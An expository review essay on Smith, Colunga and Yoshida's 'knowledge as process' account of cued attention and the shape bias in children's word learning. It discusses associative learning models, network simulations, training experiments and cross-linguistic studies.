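# Linda B. Smith's "knowledge as process" account of attention and early word learning

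## What the paper claims, and how it differs from accounts based on concepts

Cognitive development is the branch of psychology that studies how children come to think and know as adults do. In *First Principles Organize Attention to and Learning About Relevant Data* (1990), Rochel Gelman, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, framed one of its central problems as a question about attention. She asked how children come to attend to the inputs from which they can build the concepts adults have. This is difficult because the same scene supports many interpretations. Someone who points at three cups may say "one, two, three" or "cup, cup, cup", and a child who is new to language has to work out that these are different activities. Counting requires a different word for each cup, whatever the cups look like, while naming uses the same word for all of them. Gelman pointed out that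 beginners do not seem to mix the two up, and she wanted to know why.

Gelman's answer was that children start with "skeletal" principles, a separate set for each domain of knowledge, such as number or the causes of movement. These principles pick out the relevant inputs before the child has learned much about the domain. Her answer rests on the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which the linguist Noam Chomsky had made about grammar. The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky sets out the argument in his introduction to a later set of papers on the same problem, *Mechanisms of Cognitive Development* (Sloutsky, 2010). The argument is that correct generalizations require many constraints and the environment provides few, so the constraints do not come from the environment. Gelman's example was the conclusion that the integers never end, which nothing in a child's surroundings supports. Sloutsky accepts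 that the argument is valid but asks how anyone knows that the environment provides so little.

One of the papers he introduced was *Knowledge as Process* (2010), by Smith, Colunga and Yoshida. Linda B. Smith is a developmental psychologist at Indiana University who has studied children's word learning since the 1980s. Eliana Colunga of the University of Colorado and Hanako Yoshida of the University of Houston had worked with her on simulations of noun learning and on comparisons between children who speak different languages. They return to Gelman's question and answer that children learn where to attend. In their account, a cue is anything in a situation (a word, a phrase, a visible feature) that has predicted something else in the learner's past, and an outcome is whatever the cue predicts. Contextually cued attention, or cued attention, is attention that such cues direct to a property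 or a place. Psychologists had documented it thoroughly in adults. Smith and colleagues ask what part it might play in early word learning, and they acknowledge that they do so mostly without direct evidence.

### One trial with a "dax"

Most of the dispute is about a simple test called the name generalization task. An experimenter shows a child a new object, names it, and finds out which other objects the child thinks share the name. Barbara Landau, Smith and Susan Jones published the best-known version in 1988. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes a three-year-old in Bloomington, Indiana, who sees a blue wooden toy, U-shaped and about two inches square, and hears "This is a dax." The child then sees seven more toys. Some have the dax's shape but are larger or smaller, some have its size but are made of cloth or sponge, and some match its size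 and texture but have a different shape.

According to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Shape bias*, children mostly gave the name to toys of the same shape, even when the texture or size differed. This tendency to extend a new name for a solid object to things of the same shape is called the shape bias. To test whether the bias was specific to names, the researchers included a version without a name, in which they asked only which things were alike. *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, a later review of thirty years of such experiments by Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith, Colunga and Yoshida, calls the bias robust but sensitive to how an experimenter sets up the task.

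The result is interesting because the child has so little to go on. She has heard the word only once, and the toy's colour, material, size or shape could be what makes it a dax, yet she chooses as an adult would. Children do not always go by shape, either. They extend a new name for a nonsolid substance by its material. The child seems to know something about names and about kinds of things.

### Knowledge in a store and knowledge in a process

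According to the conceptual account, the child picks the sponge U because she knows that "this is a dax" introduces a name for a kind of object, and that objects of one kind tend to share a shape. The count-noun frame "a dax" marks the new word as a name for a countable thing.

This account comes with two distinctions. The first is between knowledge and the processes that use it. *Grounding Development in Cognitive Processes* (Samuelson and Smith, 2000) quotes the psychologist Frank Keil, who writes that a specific mental representation is responsible when he thinks about dogs, and that he assumes roughly the same one will be at work when he or someone else thinks about dogs later. The second is between competence, which is what the child knows, and performance, which is what she does on a given occasion with the memory and attention available to her. A child may pick the wrong toy because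 she lost track of the question, even though she knows the right principle.

This view has much in its favor. Samuelson and Smith, who reject it, credit it with remarkable progress in finding out what infants know and how distinct their knowledge of number, space, people and language is. Christine Massey and Gelman showed three- and four-year-olds photographs of unfamiliar things, including animals, wheeled objects and statues with animal-like forms, and asked whether each could go up and down a hill by itself. Seventeen of the 20 children answered according to a causal rule. The children said that the animals could and the statues could not, although the statues looked more like mammals than the non-mammalian animals did, so overall resemblance cannot explain their answers. Gelman concludes that causal principles had directed the children to the features that show whether a thing can move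 itself, but she also holds that they had learned those features by the age of three or four. Both sides therefore accept that the children used learned cues, but they disagree about what guides the learning.

Samuelson and Smith judged that the conceptual account had done less well at explaining how a child uses her knowledge in a real task within a second or two, and how the knowledge of a one-year-old becomes that of a two-year-old. The process account starts from these gaps. Smith and colleagues contrast the two accounts in a pair of diagrams. The left-hand diagram connects two levels, knowledge representations and the real-time performance of a task. The right-hand diagram has no separate store of knowledge. Processes such as attention produce the performance, and knowledge exists in how those processes work and how their history has changed them. Concepts and beliefs still appear in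 this diagram, as theorists' higher-level descriptions of the knowledge in the processes.

On the process account, the dax trial works roughly as follows. The toy is solid, and the experimenter uses a count-noun frame. In the child's past, both solid things and count-noun frames have accompanied names, such as "cup", for things that share a shape. Both cues now increase her attention to shape, so when the other toys come out, the U-shaped ones attract her. She doesn't need to consult a rule about names, though a psychologist could accurately describe her as following one.

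Samuelson and Smith use an experiment with adults to show how hard it can be to separate knowledge from processing. Robert Goldstone asked people to adjust the colour of one object until it matched another. The objects were letters and numbers, and he had arranged the colours so that the letters tended to be redder. People then judged a letter to be redder than a number with the same hue. Years of experience with letters, a few minutes of experience with coloured ones and the colour in front of them all contributed to a single judgement. Samuelson and Smith infer that nobody can attribute what a person knows at a given moment to knowledge independent of real-time processes. That inference seems too strong, since a stable category of letters could also affect the colours people see. But the experiment does make it hard to believe that behaviour will ever reveal stored knowledge separately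 from the processes that use it.

### Hunger and hormones

Smith and colleagues write that it is "not in doubt" that children have knowledge, because children generalize names systematically and differently for different kinds of thing. They dispute the nature of that knowledge, but they do not claim that toddlers have no concepts.

Smith and colleagues illustrate the point by asking why someone ate a cookie. One answer is that she was hungry. Another is that her level of the hormone leptin was low and her body had released ghrelin, a second hormone. The hormonal answer might be wrong and the hunger answer right, but the two do not compete, and watching people eat cookies will not help anyone choose between them. Nor does learning about ghrelin lead anyone to conclude that hunger does not exist. Smith and colleagues suggest that "concepts" and "word learning rules" may be related to attention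 as hunger is to hormones, as convenient names for what many processes do together.

Smith and colleagues illustrate their account with an assumption that Ellen Markman had attributed to children, that each object has only one label. When a child is shown a cup and an unfamiliar gadget and asked for "the rif", she hands over the gadget. Smith and colleagues accept Markman's description of how the child's mind operates, and propose that cue competition underlies it, in which a stronger or earlier-learned cue limits the effect of another.

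Smith and colleagues claim only that concepts may stand to attention in this way, and that attentional learning is one of several processes that the word "concept" covers. The analogy makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is. Physiologists can measure ghrelin without watching anybody eat, whereas in 2010 most of the evidence for cued attention in word learning was the same object choices that the conceptual account already explained. Smith and colleagues recognize this and call for finer measures.

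### Process plus propositions

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers could not settle the dispute in favour of processes alone by looking at which objects children choose. Let A stand for the processes of perceiving, attending, remembering and deciding, and let B stand for propositions that the child holds, such as the proposition that names for solid objects go with shape. The conceptual account needs both A and B, because a child who held the proposition but could not see or decide could not choose an object. Any pattern of choices that A alone can produce is therefore also compatible with A plus B, since a defender of concepts can say either that B played no part or that it contributed.

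The opposing account, A plus B, includes Smith and colleagues' account, A, but not the reverse. An experiment could therefore in principle favor their opponents, by producing a result that A plus B could explain and A alone could not. By explaining more choices with A, Smith and colleagues can at most argue from economy that B is an unnecessary assumption.

The argument also depends on letting B change to fit any result. A researcher who commits to a particular proposition risks being wrong. For example, if children extend names by shape because they take shape as a sign of what kind of thing an object is, then information about the kind should change how they extend a name, even if the object looks the same. Amy Booth and Sandra Waxman published an experiment along these lines in 2002. Such a test is informative but not decisive, because the experimenter usually conveys the information in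 words, which are themselves cues.

Smith and colleagues also describe their own position in ways that are hard to reconcile. Early in the paper, they treat assumptions and cue competition as compatible answers to different questions. At the end, they call the framing of concepts against processes "profoundly misguided" and write that "knowledge has no existence outside of process". If the two levels are compatible, it is unclear why someone who believes in concepts should have to give anything up.

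The two statements fit together only if "concept" has two senses. In one sense, a concept is a summary of how the whole system behaves, as hunger is. Markman's assumption can be a concept of this sort, and the process account does not contradict it. In the other sense, a concept is a stored thing that stays constant from one occasion to the next and that attention and memory draw on. Keil's representation of dogs is close to this. Smith thinks researchers who believe in such a store are wrong, not just working at a different level from her. Smith and colleagues support this denial with a general appeal to what neuroscientists now understand about the brain, and they offer no experiment with children that bears on it directly.

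Concept-based accounts treat knowledge as stored apart from the processes that use it, whereas Smith and colleagues treat it as embedded in those processes. Both kinds of account accept that children have mental representations. Smith and colleagues' account relies on them because it takes much of its mechanism from biased-competition theory, an account of selective attention in which activating the representation of one property or object comes at the expense of others, and cues influence which representations become more active.

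When the contrast is put this way, Rochel Gelman is an odd opponent. She wrote in 1990 that her principles need not be symbolic, let alone linguistic, and that at first they most likely lie in the structure of the mechanisms that process experience and direct action. One of her examples is the barn owl. A young owl's brain keeps its map of where sights come from aligned with its map of where sounds come from, and if an experimenter misaligns the two, the growing circuits realign them. The principle that there is only one space is implicit in how the circuits develop, which makes it knowledge in a process, much as in the right-hand diagram.

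Gelman and Smith still differ on where the structure comes from. For Gelman, domain-specific principles guide learning from the start, although she allows that learning may later extend or replace them. For Smith and colleagues, learning starts with one general process, which experience makes specific. The cues that accompany naming differ from those that accompany counting or finding one's way, so attention comes to work differently in each. Sloutsky summarizes the result as behaviour with the "appearance" of domain-specific knowledge. This is a little stronger than the claim Smith and colleagues make, which is that the process creates competencies that really are specific to a domain.

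### Do words refer, or only predict?

Sandra Waxman and Susan Gelman (not Rochel Gelman) had already raised a different objection in 2009. They argued that infants rely on rudimentary theories as well as statistics, and that words refer to things and are not merely associated with them. They also argued that word meanings include abstract ideas such as intention and cause, that different kinds of word link to different kinds of concept, and that words get their meaning partly from the linguistic and social systems around them. Part of their evidence was an experiment in which 18-month-olds repeatedly heard the word "whisk" while seeing a picture of a whisk. When the infants then saw the picture beside a real whisk and had to indicate the whisk, they did not choose the picture alone. They took the word to mean the real object. Waxman and Gelman argued that infants who had only linked the sound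 to the picture should have chosen the picture.

Sloutsky (2009) replied in a letter, *Theories about 'Theories'*. If infants have theories before they have concepts, he asked, what are the theories made of, and how did they get there? He argued that if the theories come from data, Waxman and Gelman's position is no different from the one they oppose. If the theories come from somewhere else, Waxman and Gelman need to explain where. As for the whisk, infants spend far more time among solid objects than among pictures, so they have long experience of nouns going with solid objects, which a short training session is unlikely to override. He thinks that saying words refer just restates what needs explaining, and he expects reference to be something that develops.

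Waxman and Gelman replied that early theories, such as those about agency or physical causes, are conceptual primitives. They argued that these theories have no simpler parts, so Sloutsky's demand to name the parts is misplaced. They also complained that he had addressed none of their four points about words. Since he grants that older children and adults hold theories, they asked him how theories arise from associations alone.

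Neither side has a full explanation. Calling something a primitive means that it isn't made of anything simpler, but doesn't explain how infants come to have it. Sloutsky's reading of the whisk experiment is plausible, but he offered it after the fact, and it requires a general link between nouns and solid objects, which goes well beyond pairing one sound with one picture. Smith and colleagues set out to explain this kind of link a year later.

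Their paper best answers the objection's claim that different kinds of word go with different kinds of meaning. If "a dax" has predicted shape in the past and an adjective frame such as "a dax one" has predicted other properties, then a noun and an adjective will direct attention to different properties. The linguistic system also fits easily into the account, because the cues work together and a language supplies many of them.

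The social system gets less attention there, but Samuelson and Smith had already tried to include it. Nameera Akhtar and colleagues had found that two-year-olds take an ambiguous new name to mean the object that is new to the speaker, which suggests that they consider the speaker's point of view. Samuelson and Smith got children to make the same choice by making an object stand out through its location in the room, with no difference in what the speaker had seen. They propose that whatever attracts a child's attention will often attract an adult's too, so ordinary attention leads the child to what the adult means. The result shows that a child can make the choice without considering the speaker, but not whether the children in Akhtar's experiment considered her.

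Abstract ideas are harder to explain this way. Learned links among eyes, feet and self-movement might lead a child to expect feet on a thing that has eyes, but that expectation is not yet an idea of intention or cause, and Smith and colleagues do not extend their account that far.

Smith and colleagues say that words, "whatever else they are", are also cues for attention. This careful wording leaves room for reference but does not explain it. Cued attention can explain why a child who hears "dax" looks at the shape of the toy in front of her, but it explains less when there is no toy. Luchkina and Waxman (2021) give the everyday example of someone who asks where she left her wallet. An infant learning the word "wallet" from that question cannot find the referent by looking, and has to link the word to a mental representation of something absent. Smith and colleagues could reply that a cue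 may activate a representation of something out of sight, and biased-competition theory includes representations they could use. But their proposal concerns how information is selected from a scene, and they do not work out how a word comes to stand for something outside it.

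## How learned cues direct attention: learning experiments and simulations

Smith and colleagues take their mechanism from research on conditioning and on how adults learn to predict things. In a typical experiment, a learner repeatedly sees or hears one or more cues followed by an outcome, such as a tone and a light before a shock, or two symptoms before the name of a disease. What the learner picks up about a cue depends on how often it occurs with the outcome, and also on which other cues are present, how noticeable they are, and what each has predicted before. The version below puts Smith and colleagues' table of the main patterns into words, with A, B and C for cues and X and Y for outcomes.

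| Pattern | First phase | Second phase | What the learner links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing | A and B together, then X | none | A with X |
| Blocking | A, then X | A and B together, then X | A with X |
| Latent inhibition | B, then nothing | A and B together, then X | A with X |
| Highlighting | A and B together, then X | A and C together, then Y | C with Y |
| Mutual exclusivity | A, then X | A and B together, then Y | B with Y |

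### How cues compete

In overshadowing, a loud tone and a dim light always come together before a shock. Either could serve as a warning, but the learner relies on the tone and learns little about the light. Blocking has the same result even when the cues are equally strong. The tone first predicts the shock on its own, and then the experimenter adds the light. The light is now as good a predictor as the tone, but the learner already expects the shock and learns little about the light. In latent inhibition, the light first appears without consequences. When it later becomes a reliable warning, the learner is slow to treat it as one.

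In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that accounts for overshadowing and blocking. A review article, *Theories of Associative Learning* (2001), calls theirs the most influential theory in the field. The rule is:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between one cue and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in that strength on a single trial. The learning rate, αβ, combines how noticeable the cue is (α) with how readily the outcome supports learning (β). λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, usually 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, or how strongly the learner expects the outcome. Learning therefore depends on surprise, the difference between λ and ΣV, which is the same for every cue on a trial.

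Blocking follows from the Rescorla-Wagner model. After enough trials with the tone alone, the tone's strength is 1. When the light joins it, ΣV is 1 + 0 and the error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the light gains no strength however long training continues. If the first phase stops early, blocking is only partial. In *Rescorla-Wagner Model*, a Florida State University class exercise, the old cue starts at a strength of 0.8 with a learning rate of 0.5, and the new cue starts at 0 with a rate of 0.2. They share the remaining 0.2 of strength in proportion to their rates, so the new cue never gets beyond about 0.06.

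In an example of overshadowing, the tone has a learning rate of 0.4 and the light 0.1, and both start with a strength of zero. On the first trial the error is 1, so the tone gains 0.4 and the light 0.1. The error is now 0.5, so the second trial adds 0.2 and 0.05. The error keeps halving, and the tone approaches 0.8 and the light 0.2. Trained alone, the light would have approached 1. This overshadowing is mild, because the final strengths have the same 4-to-1 ratio as the learning rates. Smith and colleagues describe cases with little or no learning about the weaker cue, which the rule produces only if the two rates are very far apart.

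The rule does not produce latent inhibition. When the light appears and nothing follows, λ and the light's strength are both 0, so the error is 0 and nothing changes. Under the rule, the light should enter the second phase as if it were new. The learner has evidently learned something that V does not represent, perhaps that the light is not worth attending to. *An elemental model of associative learning* (McLaren and Mackintosh, 2000) dealt with this by keeping an error-correcting rule and letting a cue's salience change with experience. Such additions matter for the process account because they let learning change attention.

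### Why highlighting requires a shift of attention

Smith and colleagues rely most on a pattern called highlighting. In a simple example, people first learn that a red square belongs to category X, and later that a red circle belongs to category Y, with some red squares still mixed in. The Indiana University psychologist John Kruschke explains in *Highlighting* (2009) that people then shown red alone mostly choose X, while people shown the square and circle cues together mostly choose Y. Red goes with both categories and each shape goes with one, so someone who had learned this simple structure would have no preference in either test. A general preference for whatever they learned first could explain why people choose X for red, but not why they choose Y for the two shapes.

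The Rescorla-Wagner rule fails here too. With equal learning rates and enough mixed training, red ends at a strength of 1/3 for each category. The square ends at 2/3 for X and −1/3 for Y, and the circle ends at −1/3 for X and 2/3 for Y. Red alone then predicts both categories equally, and so do the two shapes together (2/3 − 1/3 for each). Several Bayesian models fail for the related reason that they treat every trial as equally informative, regardless of when it occurred.

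Kruschke builds on a suggestion by Medin and Edelson. When red and circle first appear with Y, red leads the learner to wrongly expect X. Moving attention from red to circle reduces the error, and the learner then forms a strong link between circle and Y. Kruschke's models simultaneously learn how to distribute attention when certain cues are present and what the attended cues predict. This shift in attention makes the new category easier to learn and leaves the link between red and X largely intact. Smith and colleagues want the same combination for word learning, in which a child has to learn new words without losing old ones.

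Researchers still disagree about what causes the shift. *Attention biases in the inverse base-rate effect*, by Chen, Don and Livesey, examines whether it comes from the error or just from the novelty of the later cue. The inverse base-rate effect is closely related to highlighting, but one outcome is rarer than the other. Smith and colleagues describe the shift as automatic, but it may take some effort. The Psychonomic Society's *Don't think too much … it might make you irrational* describes an experiment by Lenard Dome and Andy Wills in which the inverse base-rate effect shrank when people did a second task at the same time. Two attention-shifting models had predicted that distraction could do this. If the shift needs spare capacity, toddlers might show less of it than adults.

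### Does the "rif" task fit the table?

The table's last row applies the same reasoning to the "rif" task, in which the child hands over the unfamiliar object instead of the cup. The child has already learned that the word "cup" (A) goes with cups (X). When she meets a new word, "rif" (B), and a new object (Y), she links the two. Markman attributes this to an assumption. On the cue-competition reading, the established link between "cup" and the cup interferes with linking "rif" to the cup, so the child links it to the unfamiliar object.

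The row doesn't fit the task very well. It requires cue A, the word "cup", to be present along with B in the second phase, but nobody says "cup" on the test trial. The child does see a cup, but in this row the object is the outcome X.

One repair is to treat objects as cues and words as outcomes, as Yoshida and Burling (2012) do in an article also called *Highlighting*. In their version, a naming situation plus a cup predicts the word "cup", and a naming situation plus a new object predicts a new word. The shared cue is the naming situation, which is present both times, so this version matches highlighting much better. But the child in the task hears a word and has to find an object, so she must use the association in reverse. Their version also leaves out the cup that is in front of her on the test trial.

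The tasks also differ in feedback, and relabelling does not remove this difference. In a highlighting experiment, the learner sees red and circle and then finds out that the answer is Y. In the "rif" task, nobody tells the child which object is the rif, so she has to work it out herself. A shift of attention can explain what someone learns from an answer, but to explain how the child produces one, the process account needs competition at the moment of choice. For instance, the cup might activate its known name so strongly that "rif" cannot attach to it. Smith and colleagues cite models by Regier and by Mayor and Plunkett in which mutual exclusivity emerges from interactions of this general kind. Cue competition remains a reasonable explanation, but it is less similar to blocking and highlighting than it appears in the table.

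Children's memory for new names supports this reading. As Yoshida and Burling report, Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson found that children who had picked the right object on one such trial did not remember the new name five minutes later. Yoshida and Burling suggest that the choice may depend more on attention in the moment. That fits competition during the choice better than it fits highlighting, whose defining result is a strong and lasting link between the new cue and the new outcome.

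Peter Juslin and colleagues proposed a rival explanation of the adult results that resembles Markman's. In their account, people who see the square and circle cues together recognize that the combination is unfamiliar, rule out the category they know well, and choose the other. Kruschke replies that highlighting still occurs when people know both categories well, so elimination cannot be the cause. That reply does not apply to the "rif" task, where elimination should work because the child knows the name of one object and not the other.

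Alternatively, the child may reason that the speaker would have said "cup" if she had wanted the cup. Preissler and Carey (2005), in *The role of inferences about referential intent in word learning*, tested this with 20 children with autism, aged five to nine. In one experiment, an adult said a new word while looking at her own toy and not at the child's. Only 39 percent of the children with autism took the word to mean the adult's toy, compared with 80 percent of typically developing two-year-olds. But when the same children heard a new word and had to pick its referent from one familiar and one unfamiliar item, they chose the unfamiliar item 82 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a new group of two-year-olds. Children therefore don't seem to need to infer the speaker's intention to make this choice. The result doesn't rule out either Markman's assumption or cue competition.

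### When cues support one another

In blocking and overshadowing, one cue reduces what a person learns about another. Smith and colleagues' account also requires cues to help each other, which they explain by coherent covariation, in which many cues and outcomes predict one another. In the simplest case, a person has to learn a link between a and b. Experiments by Dorrit Billman and James Knutson, among others, show that the link becomes stronger if a third cue, c, occurs with both. The link stays stronger even when c is no longer present. With many such cues, the joint effect can exceed the sum of the separate links, and no single cue is essential.

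Smith and colleagues use learned cues to explain an odd result from Rochel Gelman's work. After hearing that a ball-like thing with eyes and no feet could move by itself, preschool children said they had seen feet on it. In the children's experience, things with eyes tend to have fur, faces and feet, and to move on their own. Each of these properties therefore draws attention to the others and makes them easier to detect, so an ambiguous bump can look like a foot. However, Smith and colleagues' diagram of this process is hypothetical, and a child who believed that self-moving things need feet might give the same report.

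Smith and colleagues also do not specify when adding a redundant cue will weaken learning through competition and when it will strengthen learning through mutual support. The difference may arise partly because cues in blocking compete to predict one outcome that the experimenter supplies, whereas in coherent covariation each cue is also an outcome that the others predict. Word learning involves both kinds of prediction. Without a more exact rule, the account could explain either result after the fact.

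### From learned links to what a person sees

The evidence that learning a link between a cue and an outcome can also change attention comes partly from visual search, in which people look for a target in a crowded display. Marvin Chun and Yuhong Jiang found that people detect the target faster when they have seen the arrangement of items before, an effect psychologists call contextual cueing. The benefit can appear after a single exposure and grows with repetition, and people do not notice that they are using the arrangement. The usual explanation is that the whole display has become a cue to the target's location.

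In the name generalization task, though, a cue has to direct attention to a property such as shape rather than to a place. Smith and colleagues point to other studies in which cues improve the processing of particular features. They also cite recordings from the visual system in which learned cues raised neurons' baseline firing and changed how those neurons responded to properties of the target. These studies make it plausible that learned cues can direct attention to properties as well as places, but they don't show that a phrase like "this is a dax" does this in toddlers.

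Smith and colleagues place attention within three nested time scales. The longest is the years over which a child builds up associations. Within it is the task, in which recent events and the current context make some cues and outcomes more active than others. The shortest is the moment, in which the things in view compete for attention. Long-term associations and the task both influence what the child attends to in the moment, and each moment of attention adds a little to the long-term associations. A single general process could become specialized in this way, because a child who has often attended to shape while hearing names will learn more about shape the next time she hears one.

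Smith and colleagues illustrate the result with salience maps, which show how strongly each part of a scene attracts attention. The map for the same scene changes with the context. Three cups on a table might have one map when someone is naming them and another when someone is counting them. The maps depict the hypothesis, and Smith and colleagues did not measure them in children.

### What a network learned from early nouns

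A simulation leaves less room for after-the-fact explanation because its builder must choose a learning rule and an input. In *From the Lexicon to Expectations About Kinds* (2005), Colunga and Smith asked whether the nouns that young children know contain enough regularity to teach a learner to attend to the shape of solid things and the material of nonsolid ones. According to the article, the input was 24 artificial categories with the same proportions and exceptions as 149 early English nouns. Adults had judged whether the things each noun names are solid and whether they are alike in shape or material. Smith and colleagues later described the input differently, as features of 300 early nouns.

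The network had one unit for each word, two units for solid and nonsolid, and patterns of activity for shape and material. A layer of hidden units connected the words to these features. To teach it a word like "ball", the program activated the word's unit, the solid unit, a fixed shape pattern and a material pattern that varied at random from one ball to the next. The learning rule strengthened connections between units that were active together. Colunga and Smith also included exceptions such as "bubble", which names a nonsolid thing by its shape.

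They then presented new shapes and materials without names, and compared the hidden-layer activity for each item with the activity for an item of the same shape and an item of the same material. In all ten trained networks, solids produced more similar activity when they shared a shape, and nonsolids when they shared a material. This general tendency came from the connections the networks had formed in learning particular words, without a programmed rule about solids.

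The networks did not always match children. They grouped nonsolids by material even before training, whereas children usually show that tendency later than the shape bias. This happened because Colunga and Smith had given the nonsolids a narrow range of simple shapes, like those of puddles and smears, so two nonsolids differed mainly in material. They predicted that the shapes of nonsolids would matter for children too, and tested this with 12 children under two and a half. The children chose by material when the substances lay in mounds and smears, but not when they had more constructed shapes. This result supports the simulation, though the study was small.

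The simulation's results also depended on the input. Networks that learned only the English nouns grouped simply shaped solids by material, unlike English-speaking children. When Colunga and Smith added units for count and mass grammar (the difference between "a cup" and "some water"), nine of ten networks grouped these solids by shape.

Colunga and Smith interpret their results in two ways. In the narrow interpretation, the networks are tools for measuring regularities in the input, and they show that early nouns contain enough structure to produce the biases. In the broad interpretation, which Colunga and Smith prefer, children learn in a way similar to the networks. The simulations support the narrow interpretation well but show only that the broad one is possible, because a different kind of learner could extract the same regularities. The networks also had no separate mechanism for moving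 attention of the kind Kruschke added, so "attending to shape" here means that shape had more influence on the hidden layer.

Someone could also object that children's nouns have this structure because children already prefer shape and learn nouns that fit this preference. Colunga and Smith reply that vocabularies of fewer than 25 nouns show little of this structure, and that the nouns children know closely match the nouns they hear. These findings weaken the objection somewhat, but the simulation cannot rule it out, because the networks did not select which words to learn.

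### Later networks

Since the 2010 paper by Smith and colleagues, which makes no claim about AI systems, other researchers have used the shape bias to compare neural networks with children. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, found that a small network needed far less training to develop a shape bias than Colunga and Smith had given theirs. After three examples of each of four shape-based categories, it matched new objects by shape 80 percent of the time, where chance was one in three. A network that worked from images reached 75 percent with six examples of each of eight categories. When the names went with colour instead, the networks developed a colour bias and needed less data to do so. The bias in these networks therefore came from how the names were organized, not from anything special about shape.

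Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on large collections of photographs classify by texture, so that they might label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, retested such networks with a procedure closer to the one used with children. One widely used network selected the shape match on only 2 percent of trials when the texture filled the whole picture, but on slightly more than half when the texture stayed inside the object. An untrained network also showed a shape bias in this test, so a shape bias alone does not show that a network learned it.

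The most recent comparison is Qiu and Leong's *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026). They taught the same new categories to 24 children aged five to seven and to an image-recognition network, with one, three or six of the six training pairs labelled. With one labelled pair and closely matched examples, the children scored 100 percent on categories defined by shape and 69 percent on those defined by size. The network scored 53 percent on shape and 91 percent on size. More labels helped the network with shape, but only when the examples were closely matched. The children had already spent years learning names for things, and Qiu and Leong leave the effects of earlier training on networks to future work. Their experiment therefore does not test whether a history of learning shape-based names would make the network behave more like the children, as the process account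 would predict.

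## What children choose when they hear a new name

In the name generalization task, children extend names for solid, inanimate things by shape and names for nonsolid substances by material. When an object has eyes or legs, they extend its name only to things that resemble it in several ways, such as in both shape and texture. Smith and colleagues call these results highly reliable, and researchers on both sides of the dispute have obtained them.

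On the process account, each of the three patterns should grow stronger as a child learns more names of the matching kind. Smith and colleagues pooled data from several of their own experiments and compared each child's choices with how many nouns of the matching kind the child could say, according to a parent. The correlation was .60 between artifact names and choices by shape, .59 between substance names and choices by material, and .70 between animal names and choices by several similarities. Differences in vocabulary were associated with a third to a half of the variation in children's choices.

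These correlations do not show that learning nouns trains attention. Children who already attend to shape may learn object names faster, or both may depend on something else, such as a growing understanding of what kinds of things there are. Age is a less likely explanation, because Kucker and colleagues report that vocabulary predicts the shape bias better than age does. Most early names for solid things apply to things of the same shape, but a few, such as "chalk" and "ice", apply to things of the same material. Kucker and colleagues cite Lynn Perry and Larissa Samuelson's finding that children who know more of these material-based names are less likely to extend a new name by shape. A general advantage in language would not explain that. Still, only an experiment that changes what children learn can show whether the learning causes the bias.

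### Teaching a shape bias to one-year-olds

Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) ran such an experiment in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*. They recruited 16 children aged 17 months, who were too young to extend names systematically by shape, and trained eight of them. Once a week for seven weeks, each of the eight played with four pairs of objects and heard a name for each pair ("wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug"). The two objects in a pair had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. During the five minutes with each pair, the experimenter named each object at least ten times. She also brought out an object of a different shape, said it was not a dax, and put it away.

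In the eighth week, the children had to extend the trained names to new objects, choosing among one that matched in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The trained children chose the shape match 88 percent of the time and the untrained children 36 percent, where guessing would give 33. A week later, the experimenter used new names as well as new objects. The trained children still chose by shape 70 percent of the time, against 34 percent for the others, so they had learned something about names in general from four names. The training also seemed to help them at home. According to their parents, the trained children learned an average of 41 object names over eight weeks and the untrained children 14. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned.

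Parents of the trained children might have started teaching more names, so a second experiment gave all the parents similar visits to the laboratory. It split 24 new children into three groups. The first received the original training, with names for same-shape pairs, the second learned names for pairs that matched in colour or texture, and the third played with the same-shape pairs without hearing names for them. All three groups learned what the objects in their own training pairs had in common. But only the first group extended new names for new objects by shape, on 65 percent of trials. The figure was 34 percent for the second group and 32 percent for the third. The first group also gained more object names than either of the other groups.

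This is the best evidence from children's choices that learning names can cause a shape bias. The children trained without names learned to attend to the shapes of the training objects but did not carry this over to new names, so names apparently have to be present during learning to direct attention later. However, each group had only eight children, and the parents who reported the vocabulary counts knew about the training. Smith and colleagues also point out that the training categories were unusually clear, since real categories depend on more than shape.

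The experiment also does not show what the children learned. They may have learned to attend to shape whenever they heard a name, or they may have concluded that things with the same name have the same shape. Smith and colleagues inferred a change in attention but left measuring it to future work.

### English, Japanese and Spanish

If words and visible features belong to one system of cues, children should be most sensitive to the differences that their language marks most often. English speakers constantly mark whether a noun is count or mass. Japanese has no systematic count-mass distinction, but when its speakers say where something is, they must use the verb "iru" if it is animate and "aru" if it is not. Smith and colleagues therefore expect English-speaking children to distinguish solids from nonsolids earlier and more sharply, and Japanese-speaking children to do the same for things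 with and without eyes.

Experiments by Imai and Gentner and by Yoshida and Smith found differences between English-speaking and Japanese-speaking children. Kucker and colleagues report that English-speaking two-year-olds go by shape even when an object has eyes, and take texture into account only at about three. Japanese-speaking two-year-olds already use both shape and texture.

Children who speak different languages differ in other ways too, so Yoshida and Smith (2005) gave Japanese children a cue that Japanese lacks. For four weeks they taught monolingual children to extend names for solids by shape and names for nonsolids by material. Some of the children also heard added words that worked like the English count and mass markers. They then tested children from both groups with or without these words, in a 2 × 2 design. The children trained with the words did better, even with things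 they had never seen and even when tested without the words.

The words had therefore strengthened the link between solidity and shape, as coherent covariation predicts, as well as guiding children's choices during the test. Cue competition would have weakened that link. A defender of the conceptual account could still say that the children had learned from the words that objects and substances are different kinds of thing.

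In another study, Yoshida and Smith showed Japanese- and English-speaking children an object with protrusions that could be legs or wires. Both groups could see them either way, depending on the context. When the context favoured neither, the Japanese-speaking children more often saw legs and extended the object's name to things that were similar in several ways, while the English-speaking children more often saw wires and extended it to things with the same shape. Years of hearing "iru" and "aru" may have made the Japanese-speaking children quicker to notice signs of life, or both groups may have noticed the same features and interpreted them differently.

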